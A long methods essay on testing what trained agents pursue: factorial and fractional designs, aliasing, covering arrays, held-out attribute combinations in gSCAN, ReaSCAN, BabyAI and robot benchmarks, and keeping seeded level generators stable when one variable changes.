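An *interaction* means that the effect of one factor depends on the setting of another. Wu (2017), in *A fresh look at effect aliasing and interactions*, builds it from *conditional main effects*, such as the effect of A when B is at +:

$$\text{CME}(A|B+)=\bar y(A+|B+)-\bar y(A-|B+),$$

$$\text{INT}(A,B)=\tfrac12\{\text{CME}(A|B+)-\text{CME}(A|B-)\}.$$

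Yellow adds 0.05 to the rate at the right end and 0.10 in the middle, so the interaction is ½(0.05 − 0.10) = −0.025.

The two conditions at the right end can't show whether the agent is seeking coins or running right, because both goals lead there. The rates of 0.95 and 0.90 mostly measure whether the agent can get through the level. They are a useful check on competence, but both main effects also depend on them. An agent that ran right just as consistently but died in half of the levels would have a much smaller position effect, despite having the same goal.

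The evidence about the goal comes from the middle of the level. A competent agent that sought coins should touch nearly all of them there, provided they were no harder to reach than at the right end. The observed rates of 0.30 and 0.20 fit much better with an agent that goes right and touches the coins that lie on its path. Colour may still have a small influence, best estimated by the conditional effect of 0.10. The main effect of 0.075 is lower because it averages in the right end, where the agent touches almost every coin regardless of colour.

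This ceiling also makes the interaction hard to interpret. On the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), yellow adds 0.75 at the right end and 0.54 in the middle. The interaction becomes positive, so its sign depends on the scale. A tester who reports an interaction calculated from rates near 0 or 1 should also give the rates.

*Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs* defines an effect for each unit as the average of half its possible outcomes minus the average of the other half. A plot of land can get only one treatment in a given season, so nobody can observe all those outcomes in a field trial. In a simulator, however, a tester can run the same coin level in all four conditions and calculate the position effect for that level. Calculating it for each level shows whether an average of 0.675 comes from similar effects in every level, or from an effect of 1 in about two thirds of levels and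 none in the rest.

### Confounded training as a design

Training is also an experiment on the agent, with a design that no statistician would choose. Consider the places an agent can go in the CoinRun levels used for training:

| Place | Has the coin | Is the right end | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| right end | + | + | 10 |
| anywhere else | − | − | 0 |

The two feature columns are identical. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) gives an example of the same pattern in a chemical experiment, where every run at 250 degrees uses 1.0 per cent catalyst and every run at 200 degrees uses 1.5 per cent. The same subtraction estimates both the temperature effect and the catalyst effect, so the result could reflect either one or any mixture of them.

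In the coin game, let *c* be 1 if a place has the coin and 0 otherwise, and let *e* be 1 if the place is the right end and 0 otherwise. The formula *ac* + *be* predicts every reward exactly if *a* + *b* = 10. The coin could be worth 10 and the right end 0, or the reverse, or each could be worth 5. The formula 10*ce*, which gives a reward of 10 only for a coin at the right end, fits equally well. These formulas correspond to different candidate goals.

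Statisticians call effects *aliased* if the data can't separate them. Wu notes that designers do not allow two main effects to be aliased, because the factors would lose their meaning. Outside designed experiments, aliasing often arises without anyone choosing it. Rosenbaum and Zubizarreta (2024), in *Effect Aliasing in Observational Studies*, describe how a law can determine who gets a benefit, so that eligibility and treatment coincide. They point out that repeating such a design many times does not remove the aliasing. Likewise, adding more CoinRun levels with the coin at the right end does not separate the effect of the coin from that of its position.

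Rosenbaum and Zubizarreta also describe a check that works for any set of conditions, including one with impossible combinations removed. The tester writes the design as a table of numbers, with a column for each effect, and finds which columns are linear combinations of others. Some effects may still be estimable even when the full set of effects is not.

The analogy is limited because an analyst who finds two aliased effects can report that the data do not separate them, whereas a training run always produces one particular network.

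### Sixteen conditions or eight

Suppose the tester varies the coin's position, colour, shape and number. Each factor has its training setting (+) and one new setting (−). When there is a second coin, it always goes beside the first so that position stays well defined. A full factorial design has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 conditions.

A *fractional factorial design* uses only some of the possible combinations of factor levels. With four two-level factors, the usual half fraction crosses three fully and sets the fourth to the product of their signs. If trained values are coded +1 and new values −1, a condition with a new position, a new colour and the trained shape gets the trained count, because (−1)(−1)(+1) = +1.

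| Position | Colour | Shape | Count | Features changed from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | + | 0 |
| + | + | − | − | 2 |
| + | − | + | − | 2 |
| + | − | − | + | 2 |
| − | + | + | − | 2 |
| − | + | − | + | 2 |
| − | − | + | + | 2 |
| − | − | − | − | 4 |

Each factor has four plus and four minus signs, so the tester can still calculate every main effect. The price is that each one now has an alias. *Generators and defining relationships* gives a quick way to find them. Write P, C, S and N for the columns of position, colour, shape and count, with +1 and −1 as entries. Any column multiplied by itself is a column of ones, written I. The design starts from

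$$N=PCS.$$

Multiplying both sides by N gives

$$I=PCSN.$$

To find the alias of an effect, multiply it by PCSN and cancel any letter that occurs twice. For position, P × PCSN = CSN, the interaction of the other three factors. The full list is:

| Effect | Indistinguishable from |
|---|---|
| position | colour × shape × count |
| colour | position × shape × count |
| shape | position × colour × count |
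| count | position × colour × shape |
| position × colour | shape × count |
| position × shape | colour × count |
| position × count | colour × shape |

As Rocke explains, each estimate from the half fraction is the sum of the two effects in its row. Setting the count to the product of only two factors, such as N = PS, would be worse because it would alias the main effect of position with the interaction of shape and count, and two-way interactions are usually larger than three-way ones.

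*Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019) names the two assumptions that justify running only a fraction of the conditions. Under *effect hierarchy*, main effects matter more than interactions, and simple interactions matter more than complicated ones. Under *effect sparsity*, only a few effects are important. When effects are sparse, one of the four factors may have no influence at all, in which case the eight conditions are a full factorial design in the other three.

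### When the half fraction misleads

Rocke argues for hierarchy on the grounds that a smooth function is nearly linear over a small region, so its higher-order terms are small. This argument is reasonable for a modest change in temperature, but much weaker for a neural network shown a blue square instead of a yellow disc, because the change is large and the network may respond abruptly. There is some evidence of interactions between features in CoinRun, where jbkjr and Langosco concluded that the network's detection of coins depended on context.

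Take an agent that touches a coin only if its position, colour and shape all match training, and that ignores the count. In the half fraction it succeeds only in the first condition. The tester then calculates the count effect as

$$\frac{1+0+0+0}{4}-\frac{0+0+0+0}{4}=0.25,$$

and gets the same value for position, colour and shape. The true count effect is zero, and the 0.25 comes entirely from the three-way interaction. An agent that also needed the trained count would produce the same eight results. More episodes would not help, because these agents behave differently only when two coins of the trained colour and shape are at the right end, and the half fraction leaves out that condition.

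The half fraction omits all four conditions that differ from training in exactly one feature. They are in the other half, where N = −PCS. Running that half too completes the 16 conditions and removes every alias.

The US standards agency NIST describes a smaller repair for two-way interactions, which adds only four conditions. The tester picks a factor, takes the four conditions in which it has one setting, and repeats them with its other setting. For the coin game, it makes sense to repeat the four conditions that have the coin at the right end, this time with the coin in the middle. The tester then has all eight combinations of colour, shape and count with the coin in the middle, where the agent's goal matters, plus four conditions with the coin at the right end to check competence.

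Wu describes another method, which sometimes separates aliased two-way interactions without new runs. In a filtration experiment, the analysis replaced a main effect and an interaction with one conditional effect, the effect of stirring rate at low formaldehyde concentration. An analogous finding for an agent would be that colour matters only when the coin is away from the right end. But the method assumes that only a few effects are important. When the agent is already trained and a simulator is available, running the missing conditions is usually safer than relying on that assumption.

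Fractional designs are more valuable when the conditions apply to *training*. If a tester wants to know how four features of the training levels influence the goal an agent learns, every condition needs at least one new agent. At 24 GPU-hours for each Procgen agent, 16 conditions take 384 GPU-hours and eight take 192. However, it may be better to use a simpler maze in which the tester can run all 16.

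Fractional designs become hard to avoid as the number of factors grows. Six features with two settings each give 64 conditions. Chang and Wong (2026), in *Two-level non-regular fractional factorial designs for public health studies*, recommend a 12-condition design in which all four combinations of settings appear equally often for every pair of factors. If only four of the six factors matter, the design can estimate all their main effects and two-way interactions, whichever four they are. A common 16-condition fraction can do this for only 12 of the 15 possible sets of four. Both results assume that interactions among three or more factors are negligible, so neither design would be safe for testing the agent that needs three matching features.

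### One change at a time, and covering arrays

A simpler plan is to start from the training arrangement and change each feature by itself, which takes five conditions for four features. This plan would correctly identify the agent that ignores the count, which the half fraction could not.

Changing one feature at a time misses any joint effect that appears only when two features change together. Rocke's example is ball bearings made by the Swedish company SKF. The standard design lasted 17 hours in testing. A new heat treatment alone raised this to 26 hours, and a new outer-ring shape alone raised it to 25. Adding the two gains would predict 34 hours, but bearings with both changes lasted 85. Engineers who tested only one change at a time might have dropped both.

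The equivalent danger with an agent is a goal that either of two features can satisfy. Suppose an agent pursues anything that is yellow or round. It will go to a blue disc and to a yellow square, so a tester who makes only these single changes will conclude that neither colour nor shape matters. The tester would find the mistake by trying a blue square, which the agent would not pursue. The half fraction includes two conditions with both features changed, so combining it with the four single changes makes a good set of 12 conditions.

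*On the variability of generative artificial intelligence methods in conceptual modeling* also argues for crossing factors when testing prompts to a language model. The factors are optional parts of the prompt, such as examples, counter-examples and a request to work step by step. Crossing them can reveal combinations that matter, and it is more efficient than varying one part at a time because every run contributes to the estimate of every main effect.

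Software testers often use a different economy, the *covering array*. IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing* defines its strength *t* as the number of factors whose combinations it guarantees to include. At strength two, every pair of settings occurs somewhere. NIST (2019) contrasts this with an *orthogonal array*, in which all these combinations occur equally often, and which does not exist for every set of factors and settings. Five conditions are enough to cover all pairs in the coin game:

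| Position | Colour | Shape | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | + |
| + | − | − | − |
| − | + | − | − |
| − | − | + | − |
| − | − | − | + |

Each condition after the first keeps a single feature from training. Covering arrays also grow slowly with the number of factors. Six conditions can cover every pair among ten two-setting factors, compared with 1,024 in the full design. NIST gives the number of tests needed to cover all *t*-way combinations as roughly proportional to $v^t\log n$, for *n* factors with *v* settings each, so adding settings increases the number of tests much faster than adding factors.

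This design works well for yes-or-no questions, such as whether any pair of settings makes an object vanish from the agent's image or leaves the agent stuck. It is poor for measuring how strongly a feature influences the agent. For each pair of features, both new settings occur together in two of the five conditions and both trained settings in only one, so simple averages for one feature partly reflect the others. NIST reports that one or two factors trigger most software failures and that it has not seen a failure involving more than six, but that record comes from ordinary programs, and trained networks may not follow the same pattern.

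### Crossing training goals with test objects

Brown and Young used factorial designs for both training and testing. They crossed three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring) to get 12 goal objects, and trained one agent on each. They then retrained a copy of each agent on every red or black object, which gave 96 two-stage agents and 108 agents in total. The tests added green and two new shapes, which made the 24 objects and 276 pairs described earlier.

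The set of two-stage agents is itself a fractional design, since fully crossing 12 first goals with 12 second goals would have needed 144 agents. Brown and Young left out blue second goals because red and blue each occupy one colour channel, so they expected the results to mirror each other. This symmetry assumption is easier for a tester to check than effect hierarchy. Their later estimates of how strongly each colour shapes an agent's preferences (4.5 for red and 4.8 for blue) support it.

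Only a few of the test pairs set colour against shape. For an agent trained on a red cross, three of the 12 training objects share only its colour (the red plus, diamond and ring) and two share only its shape (the black and blue crosses). Pairing one object from each group gives 3 × 2 = 6 conflict pairs. The table also counts the other kinds of pair.

| Kind of pair | Among 12 objects | Among 24 objects |
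|---|---|---|
| red cross and any other object | 11 | 23 |
| shares only colour, shares only shape | 6 | 15 |
| both share only colour | 3 | 10 |
| both share only shape | 1 | 3 |
| one shares a feature, the other shares none | 30 | 120 |
| neither shares a feature | 15 | 105 |
| total | 66 | 276 |

Conflict pairs are about 5 per cent of the 276 pairs, so a tester who wants to compare colour with shape should report them separately. The other pairs test different things. If one object shares a single feature with the goal and the other shares none, the agent's choice shows whether that feature influences it. If neither object shares a feature with the goal, a consistent preference must come from something else, such as a resemblance between two shapes.

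Brown and Young summarized each agent's choices by giving every object a score. The probability of choosing object A over object B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Training had never required the agents to rank unfamiliar objects consistently, yet most of their choices fitted a single ranking. A tester could therefore skip some pairs and still predict most preferences.

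The average score of all objects with a given feature, such as all crosses, works like a main effect. Brown and Young used these averages to study what happened when an agent trained on two goals in turn:

- Preferences from the first stage often survived. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds.
- If both goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for it and weakened learning of the other feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on a red cross.
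- The order of the two goals could matter a great deal if they shared a feature. Brown and Young saw no strong order effect if they did not.

These are interactions between training stages. Someone who studied each goal in a separate agent and added up the results would miss them.

Within one agent, the effects of colour and shape were closer to additive. Brown and Young compared two descriptions of each agent's choices, measuring error by Kullback–Leibler divergence (lower is better). Random prediction had an error of 0.368. Using a separate value for each of the 24 objects reduced the error to 0.092, while using ten values, one for each colour and each shape, and adding them reduced it to 0.125. The additive description therefore achieved about 88 per cent of the improvement achieved with separate values. This is encouraging for fractional designs that vary test objects, though the result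 averages over many agents and over pairs that mostly involve no conflict. It does not justify leaving out combinations of training goals.

Their model of training helps explain how additive values can still produce interactions. Training raises the value of the goal object until it reaches a fixed target, and spreads the gain over features according to a fitted table of similarities, *K*. Let φ be a list of ten zeros and ones that records an object's features. If all values start at zero and training reaches the target, the value of another object *x*, as a share of the value of the goal *g*, is

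$$\frac{\phi_x\cdot K\phi_g}{\phi_g\cdot K\phi_g}.$$

With the fitted numbers, training on a red cross gives a blue cross 63 per cent of the goal's value and a red diamond 29 per cent. Cross is such a strong feature that it gains most of the value during training, and red gains little. Training on a red diamond gives a blue diamond and a red cross 42 per cent each. The influence of red thus depends on the shape it was paired with in training, even though each agent adds its values for colour and shape.

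The same calculation reproduces the order effect. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, a blue cross has 20 per cent of the final goal's value, because the red cross was already valuable when the second stage began. With the order reversed, the blue cross has 51 per cent. But order explains little of the overall variation. A version of the model that ignored order had an error of 0.153, compared with 0.151 for the full model and 0.204 for a version that used only the last goal.

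The formula predicts a tie between colour and shape for the agent trained on a red diamond, but that agent strongly preferred red. With only one agent per sequence of goals, the mismatch could be due to a fault in the formula or to chance in the training seed. Brown and Young argue that the many related sequences partly make up for the lack of repeated seeds. Their argument is reasonable for main effects, since three single-stage agents trained on crosses and four on red objects. It is weaker for an interaction that rests on one combination, where only training more agents on the same goal can separate a real joint effect from chance.

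## Testing combinations of attributes left out of training

Factorial designs vary which combinations of features an agent meets. In a *held-out combination split*, the tester keeps some combinations out of training and uses them in the test. For example, an agent might see red circles, blue squares and other objects in training, but no red squares, and then get the instruction "go to the red square" in the test.

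| | Circle | Square | Cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | train | test | train |
| Blue | train | train | train |
| Yellow | train | train | train |

Every attribute must still occur in training. If the tester removed all red objects, the agent would never learn what "red" means, and its failure would not show whether it can combine attributes. Each attribute should also occur in more than one combination. If training contained only red circles and blue squares, colour and shape would be confounded, and an agent could take "red" to mean "circle". In the table, red occurs with two shapes and squares occur in two colours, so the agent can learn each word separately.

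### What a wrong choice can show

The instruction names the target, so this split has a right answer, unlike a choice test without instructions. It measures whether the agent can apply familiar words to a new combination of attributes. A failure is harder to interpret, because the agent may have misunderstood the phrase, chosen by one attribute alone, or been unable to carry out the actions.

Recording which object the agent reaches helps distinguish between these explanations. Suppose the room contains four objects and the instruction is "go to the red square". The table shows how often idealized agents would reach each object.

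| Agent | Red square | Red circle | Blue square | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uses both words | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| uses only the colour word | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| uses only the shape word | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| ignores the instruction | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| cannot move properly | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The second and third agents have the same score, so the tester can distinguish them only by their errors. The tester can check that an agent can act by giving it a familiar instruction, such as "go to the red circle", in the same room.

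The other objects in the room, called *distractors*, determine how much the test can show. If the only distractor is a blue circle, the first three agents all score 100 per cent. Similarly, if the distractor always differs from the target in colour during training, the agent can earn every reward without learning any shape words.

### gSCAN and its nine splits

*A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) introduced gSCAN, a gridworld with written commands such as "walk to the small red circle". Its objects come in four colours, three shapes and four sizes. The models learn from more than 300,000 demonstrations, not from reward. They receive a command and a symbolic description of the grid, and must output the whole sequence of actions. The output must match the target sequence exactly, so one wrong turn on the way to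 the right object counts as a failure.

The table gives the percentage of exact matches for the first baseline, averaged over three training runs. The last column gives the percentage for a later model from *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2021), averaged over five runs. That model is a transformer in which the processing of the command and the grid can influence each other. Splits A to H share a training set, though some versions of G add demonstrations to it. Split I has its own training set.

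| Split | What is new in the test | First baseline | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | only the arrangement of objects | 97.69 | 99.95 |
| B | commands that call a yellow square "yellow" | 54.96 | 99.90 |
| C | red squares as targets | 23.51 | 99.25 |
| D | targets to the south-west | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| E | "small" for a circle of size 2 | 35.02 | 99.02 |
| F | pushing a square of size 3 | 92.52 | 99.98 |
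| G | "cautiously", after one demonstration | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| H | "while spinning" together with "pull" | 22.70 | 22.16 |
| I | sequences of more than 15 actions | 2.10 | not tested |

B and C each withhold a colour-shape combination. In B, yellow squares were targets in training, but the commands referred to them only as "the square", "the small square" or "the big square". In C, red squares appeared in training only as background objects. The baseline's scores varied widely with the training seed, with standard deviations of 39 points on B and 22 on C.

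Ruis and colleagues broke down the results on C by the wording of the command. For "the red square", the baseline succeeded 8.48 per cent of the time, about half the rate an agent would achieve by choosing an object at random and walking to it correctly. They conclude that the model could not compose a meaningful representation of a red square. The model may instead have learned that red squares are never the target, which was true throughout training. Commands that said only "the square" could help test this, but their average success rate of 52.92 per cent, against 50 per cent by chance, had a standard deviation of 37 points.

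Data augmentation, which makes new training examples by swapping parts of old ones, raised the score on C to 78.77 per cent. But it can turn a command about a red circle into one about a red square and change the target to match. This adds the combination that the tester had left out of training, so the improvement is weak evidence that the network itself had become better at combining attributes.

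Some of the lowest scores come from failures to carry out the right actions. On D, the baseline usually walked all the way west or south and then failed to turn, ending in the target's row or column 63 per cent of the time. Qiu and colleagues' model stopped at the correct position in 98 per cent of cases on G and 88 per cent on H, but did not move in the way the adverb required.

For B and C, Ruis and colleagues checked which object received most of the baseline's attention, which is the weight the network gives to each grid cell. In the failed episodes, that object was the target in 0.08 per cent of cases on B and 47 per cent on C. Nearly all the errors on B therefore look like wrong choices of object, while many on C may have come later, when the network produced the actions. Attention is only indirect evidence of which object the agent chose, and the object the agent reached would be better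 evidence.

### ReaSCAN and stronger distractors

The scores on B and C also include many cases that did not require a model to combine colour and shape. In *ReaSCAN*, Wu, Ong and colleagues (2021) found that both attributes were necessary to identify the target in only 62.7 per cent of the test cases on B and 62.5 per cent on C. On B, colour alone was enough in 25.2 per cent, shape alone in 10.6 per cent, and either one in 1.4 per cent.

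A model that reads only the colour word finds the target in the 26.6 per cent of cases on B where colour is enough. If it has two objects to choose from in the remaining cases, it guesses right in half of them, for a total of about 63 per cent. A model can therefore get a middling score on B while ignoring shape.

Wu and colleagues also pointed out that word order was irrelevant in gSCAN, because a scrambled command still had only one sensible reading. They added that the number of distractors depended on the command, so "the circle" was easier to get right by chance than a longer description.

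ReaSCAN, their replacement, adds commands with relative clauses, such as "the object that is in the same row as a blue cylinder". It chooses distractors according to the mistake they would expose:

- Changing one attribute in the command gives an object that attracts a model which misread that word.
- Swapping the attributes of two objects in the command gives one that attracts a model which ignored word order.
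- Objects that satisfy only one of two relative clauses attract a model which ignored the other clause.

On commands with two relative clauses, a model adapted from the gSCAN baseline scored 89.81 per cent with random distractors and 52.77 per cent with the designed ones. A graph network, which represents objects and their relations explicitly, fell only from 97.97 to 96.85 per cent.

The withheld combinations were harder for the graph network. It scored 92.25 per cent when the new element was the phrase "yellow square", but 42.05 per cent when red squares became targets for the first time. It had averaged 80.31 per cent on gSCAN's version of the red-square split, but the two scores are not directly comparable because ReaSCAN's commands are also longer. A later method, *NeSyCoCo* (2024), combines neural networks with symbolic programs. It outperformed earlier non-symbolic methods on ReaSCAN's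 new combinations of objects and relations and on its new sentence structures, and was competitive with them on new attribute combinations.

Qiu and colleagues' near-perfect scores did not carry over to harder commands either. They built a task with phrases such as "a blue square north of a red circle", and added distractors so that the model needed the relation to identify the target. The same type of model, trained on the new task, scored 94.66 per cent on a random split, but 64.41 per cent when red squares had not been targets or reference objects in training, and 49.58 per cent when yellow squares had not been named as targets in training.

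### Agents trained by reward

In *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) trained agents by reinforcement learning, and these generalized much better than the first gSCAN models. In one task, the agent stood in a small room with two objects and received an instruction such as "find a red ball". Training used 96 of the 100 combinations of ten colours and ten shapes, leaving out only red and green hats and red and green ice lollies.

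The distractor shared either its colour or its shape with the target. If the two kinds of trial were equally common, an agent that used only the colour word would score 75 per cent, because it would always be right when the colours differed and right half the time when they matched. Hill and colleagues' agents scored 97 per cent on the withheld combinations in a three-dimensional room and 91 per cent in a gridworld, so they must have used both words on most trials. With five agents in each world, the difference between the two scores was not statistically significant.

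They then looked for what drives this generalization:

- **How the agent sees the world.** Agents learned to lift ten objects but to put only three of them on a bed. Asked to put the other seven there, they succeeded 63 per cent of the time in the three-dimensional room and 40 per cent in the gridworld. Keeping the gridworld view centred on the agent raised 40 to 60 per cent. A larger centred view that showed the whole room gave 64 per cent, so hiding part of the room was not what helped.
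- **How many views it gets.** On the colour-shape task, an agent that could move around scored 100 per cent. A classifier with almost the same network, which saw one still image per instruction, scored 80 per cent, not far above the 75 per cent for using one word.
- **How many words it practises with.** Agents learned instructions such as "find something that is not a box". When they had practised negation with 6 words, they were right 40 per cent of the time on new words. This rose to 60 per cent with 40 words and 78 per cent with 100.

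There were only two objects, so an agent that ignored the instruction would score 50 per cent, while one that ignored only "not" would always go to the named object and score zero. The agents scored 40 per cent, and their tendency to go to the named object suggests that they had understood the noun but not how "not" should change its meaning.

The gridworld agents' score of 40 per cent on the putting task is less informative, because Hill and colleagues saw them sometimes put the wrong object on the bed and sometimes run out of time.

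BabyAI is another gridworld in which agents follow instructions, such as "put the red ball next to the box on your left". Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) designed its 19 tasks to measure how much training agents need, not whether they can recombine attributes. The easiest task has a single object in the room, so an agent can solve it without understanding any language.

*Inductive Biases for Zero-shot Systematic Generalization in Language-informed Reinforcement Learning* (Hashemi Dijujin, Razavi Rohani and colleagues, 2025) added its own split to test recombination. In four tasks, it withheld from training any instruction that mentioned a red box, yellow box, green ball, blue ball, purple key or grey key. BabyAI has six colours and three kinds of movable object, so each colour still occurred with two kinds of object in the training instructions, and each kind occurred in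 four colours. The split removed only instructions, so a red box could still be in the room during training as a wrong choice.

They trained five network designs with reinforcement learning on these tasks and two others, using two training seeds each. Their own design, which processes objects with separate modules and feeds its memory back into them, averaged 97 per cent success on the withheld instructions. Three others averaged between 74 and 76 per cent. The fifth, which mixes the instruction into the early processing of the image, averaged 9 per cent.

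That 9 per cent covers two kinds of failure. Hashemi Dijujin and colleagues report each design's return on withheld instructions and how far it fell below the training return. These figures imply that, on a task that mixes picking up, approaching and opening, the fifth design had a return of about 0.74 in training and 0.04 in the test. It had learned the task but could not handle the new combinations. On a task of putting objects next to each other, its return was about 0.16 in training and 0.12 in the test, so it had barely learned the task.

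In *Human-like compositional learning of visually-grounded concepts using synthetic environments*, Lin, Kumar and Tan (2025) trained agents to follow instructions such as "few yellow cubes" in a three-dimensional room with four possible targets. One wrong target had the right colour and shape, but its quantity or distance was chosen at random. An agent that ignored the quantity or distance word would usually find two matching targets, and so score about 50 per cent. The agents scored 76 to 79 per cent on combinations withheld from training, close to the 80 per cent at which training stopped.

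An agent trained on all eight prepositions at once (such as "above" and "behind") scored 24.8 per cent on the withheld combinations, which is chance level. But it had also failed to learn the training instructions, even after 3.5 million episodes. Agents that started with two or four prepositions learned the training combinations and scored 76 per cent on the withheld ones.

Tests of new combinations usually also use new layouts, which can themselves cause agents to fail. *Is Feedback All You Need?* (2023) controls for this by testing agents on 128 unseen level seeds with familiar combinations and another 128 with combinations withheld from training. Only the difference between the two scores is evidence of how well agents handle new combinations.

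### Robots and new combinations of familiar objects

Recent robot benchmarks use the same kind of split, and their distractors matter just as much. *Learning Action Manifold with Multi-view Latent Priors for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tests new instructions such as "Insert the pink cube into the blue cup", first with only the named objects on the table and then with familiar distractors. A robot could succeed in the first version without using either colour word, so only the second can test whether it uses them.

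A distractor can also be a familiar action. In one test from *MESA* (2026), a robot trained to put a cup in the right side of a dish drainer is told to put it in the left side. Putting the cup on the right shows that the robot can do the task but overlooked the changed word, whereas dropping the cup shows neither.

*One Word, Different Action* (2026) accounts for lost competence in its scoring by counting a combined instruction only if the robot has already solved each part separately in a matching scene. Suppose a robot solves both parts separately in 60 of 100 scenes, and the combined task in 45 of those 60. Its conditional score is 75 per cent, because the 40 scenes in which it failed at least one part are excluded.

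Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Up Strategically*, used the split in a choice test. They fine-tuned six pretrained robot policies, each on 300 demonstrations in which, for example, every colour occurred with only one kind of object. They then gave an instruction that neither object on the table fully matched, such as "grasp the blue cup" when the table held only a blue star and a red cup. The object the robot reached for showed which word had more influence.

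They scored this as the number of choices that followed the first attribute minus the number that followed the second, divided by their sum. For colour against object type, the six scores ranged from 17.5 to 57.3 per cent in favour of colour, which means the robots followed colour in about 59 to 79 per cent of the trials in which they followed either. All six policies also favoured colour over size and position, and size was usually among the weakest attributes.

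Training never separated colour from object type, and the policies' earlier training may have favoured colour, so these results don't show that the robots misunderstood "cup". The score leaves out trials in which the robot took neither object. A language model classified the videos, and its labels matched human labels 88.7 per cent of the time on a sample of 80, so small differences between policies are unreliable.

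Qi and colleagues used the ranking to choose which combinations to include in training, with more variety in the attributes that had less influence. They tested this on a real robot that had to pick up a bun of a given colour from a given place. Training on 100 demonstrations chosen this way led to 26 successes in 48 trials, compared with 18 when the 100 demonstrations were spread over random combinations. Covering all 16 combinations with 100 demonstrations also did worse than their selection, probably because each combination then had too few examples. A tester comparing two splits should therefore check both how many demonstrations each combination has and which combinations are missing.

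## Changing one variable in a seeded level generator

Many of these tests need levels that differ in only one feature. Reusing the level seed after an edit does not guarantee this, because changing the code for one feature can change the random numbers used for every other feature.

### How one extra draw changes the rest of a level

A level generator relies on a pseudorandom number generator, a routine that turns a seed into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. The same seed always gives the same sequence. Each time the level-building code needs a number, it makes a *draw*, which returns the next number $u_k$ and updates the routine's internal state from $s_k$ to $s_{k+1}$:

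$$(u_k, s_{k+1}) = F(s_k).$$

Suppose a small game has a wall with a gap in it, a goal, an enemy and one of ten backgrounds. Its generator draws whole numbers from 1 to 10 in this order:

```
rng = Generator(seed)
wall_gap   = rng.integer(1, 10)
goal_x     = rng.integer(1, 10)
enemy_x    = rng.integer(1, 10)
background = rng.integer(1, 10)
```

The tester wants goals at different heights, so she adds a draw for `goal_y` after `goal_x`. The table shows the result for a seed whose sequence begins 4, 9, 2, 6, 3.

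| Number | Use before the edit | Use after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | gap in the wall | gap in the wall |
| 9 | goal's column | goal's column |
| 2 | enemy's column | goal's height |
| 6 | background | enemy's column |
| 3 | first random event in play | background |

The enemy moved from column 2 to column 6, and the background changed from 6 to 3. Random events during play also start one number later. If the agent now misses the goal, the cause could be the goal's height, the enemy or the scenery. The wall stayed the same only because the generator drew its value before the edit, so a tester who looked only at the wall would think the seed had preserved the level.

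The same thing can happen without adding any code. Many generators pick a random square for an object and try again if the square is occupied. If the goal is moved to the square that the generator would have picked for the enemy, the generator has to pick again, which shifts every later draw.

Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, describe this fault in epidemic simulations. In their example, a vaccine protects person 1, so the program never draws an incubation time for them. Person 2 then gets a different random number than in the run without the vaccine, which can change whether they catch the disease even though nothing in the model accounts for the change.

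Some games use one random-number sequence for both gameplay and level building. DCSS's *What is seeding?* explains that the dungeon game Dungeon Crawl Stone Soup did this before version 0.23, and built each level only when the player entered it. Any change in the player's actions could therefore produce completely different later levels. In a test built this way, an agent's behaviour in one level would alter the next.

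### Four remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to give each variable its own sequence, or *stream*:

```
master = Generator(seed)
wall_rng       = Generator(master.next())
goal_rng       = Generator(master.next())
enemy_rng      = Generator(master.next())
background_rng = Generator(master.next())
```

The goal can now use any number of draws without affecting the enemy. *Driver Dojo* (2022), a driving simulator, uses a master generator in this way to seed separate generators for the roads and the traffic at every reset, so the sequence of roads and traffic is the same however the agent drives. StephenOman proposed a similar separation for a training environment based on the game NetHack, in which the program switches to a special generator while it builds a level and switches back for play.

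Streams are easy to add, but they protect variables only from changes in other streams, so changing one enemy can still change others that share `enemy_rng`. A new stream also has to come last in the list, or it will change the seeds of the streams after it.

A finer solution is to calculate each number from the seed and the name of the variable:

```
def draw(seed, name, index=0):
    return random_number(stable_hash(seed, name, index))

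goal_x     = draw(seed, "goal_x")
goal_y     = draw(seed, "goal_y")
enemy_x[i] = draw(seed, "enemy_x", i)
```

No draw depends on how many came before it, so the tester can add, remove or reorder draws without changing the others. Buffalo and colleagues recommend *counter-based* generators, which calculate each number directly from their inputs and keep no internal state. Libraries that split one random key into several numbered keys also work, as long as each variable keeps its number and requesting more keys doesn't change the earlier ones. The game RuggRogue makes levels repeatable in a related way, by creating a temporary generator whenever code needs random numbers and controlling how each generator starts.

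The drawback is that every draw needs a unique and permanent name. Leaving out the index `i` would put all the enemies in the same column. The hash function must also give the same result on every run, which Python's built-in `hash` does not do for text by default.

Both of these methods require rewriting the generator, and the rewritten version will give different levels for the old seeds. Patching avoids this by generating the complete level and then changing the result:

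```
original = generate(seed)
edited = copy(original)
edited.goal = (6, 7)
```

If the tester moves the goal in a saved state after the level is generated, the walls, enemies and background stay the same because the generator has already made its random draws. If the saved state includes the random number generator, play also begins from the same point in the random sequence. But the generator doesn't check the edited level, so the tester has to make sure that the goal is not inside a wall and that the agent can reach it.

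The last option is to store the levels as data rather than rely on seeds. Griddly's *Procedural Content Generation* shows levels written as small text maps, with one character for each wall, goal or empty square. The maze in jaxued, a library for training agents on changing levels, has a reset function that takes a stored level and a random key as separate inputs. A tester can therefore change either one while holding the other fixed.

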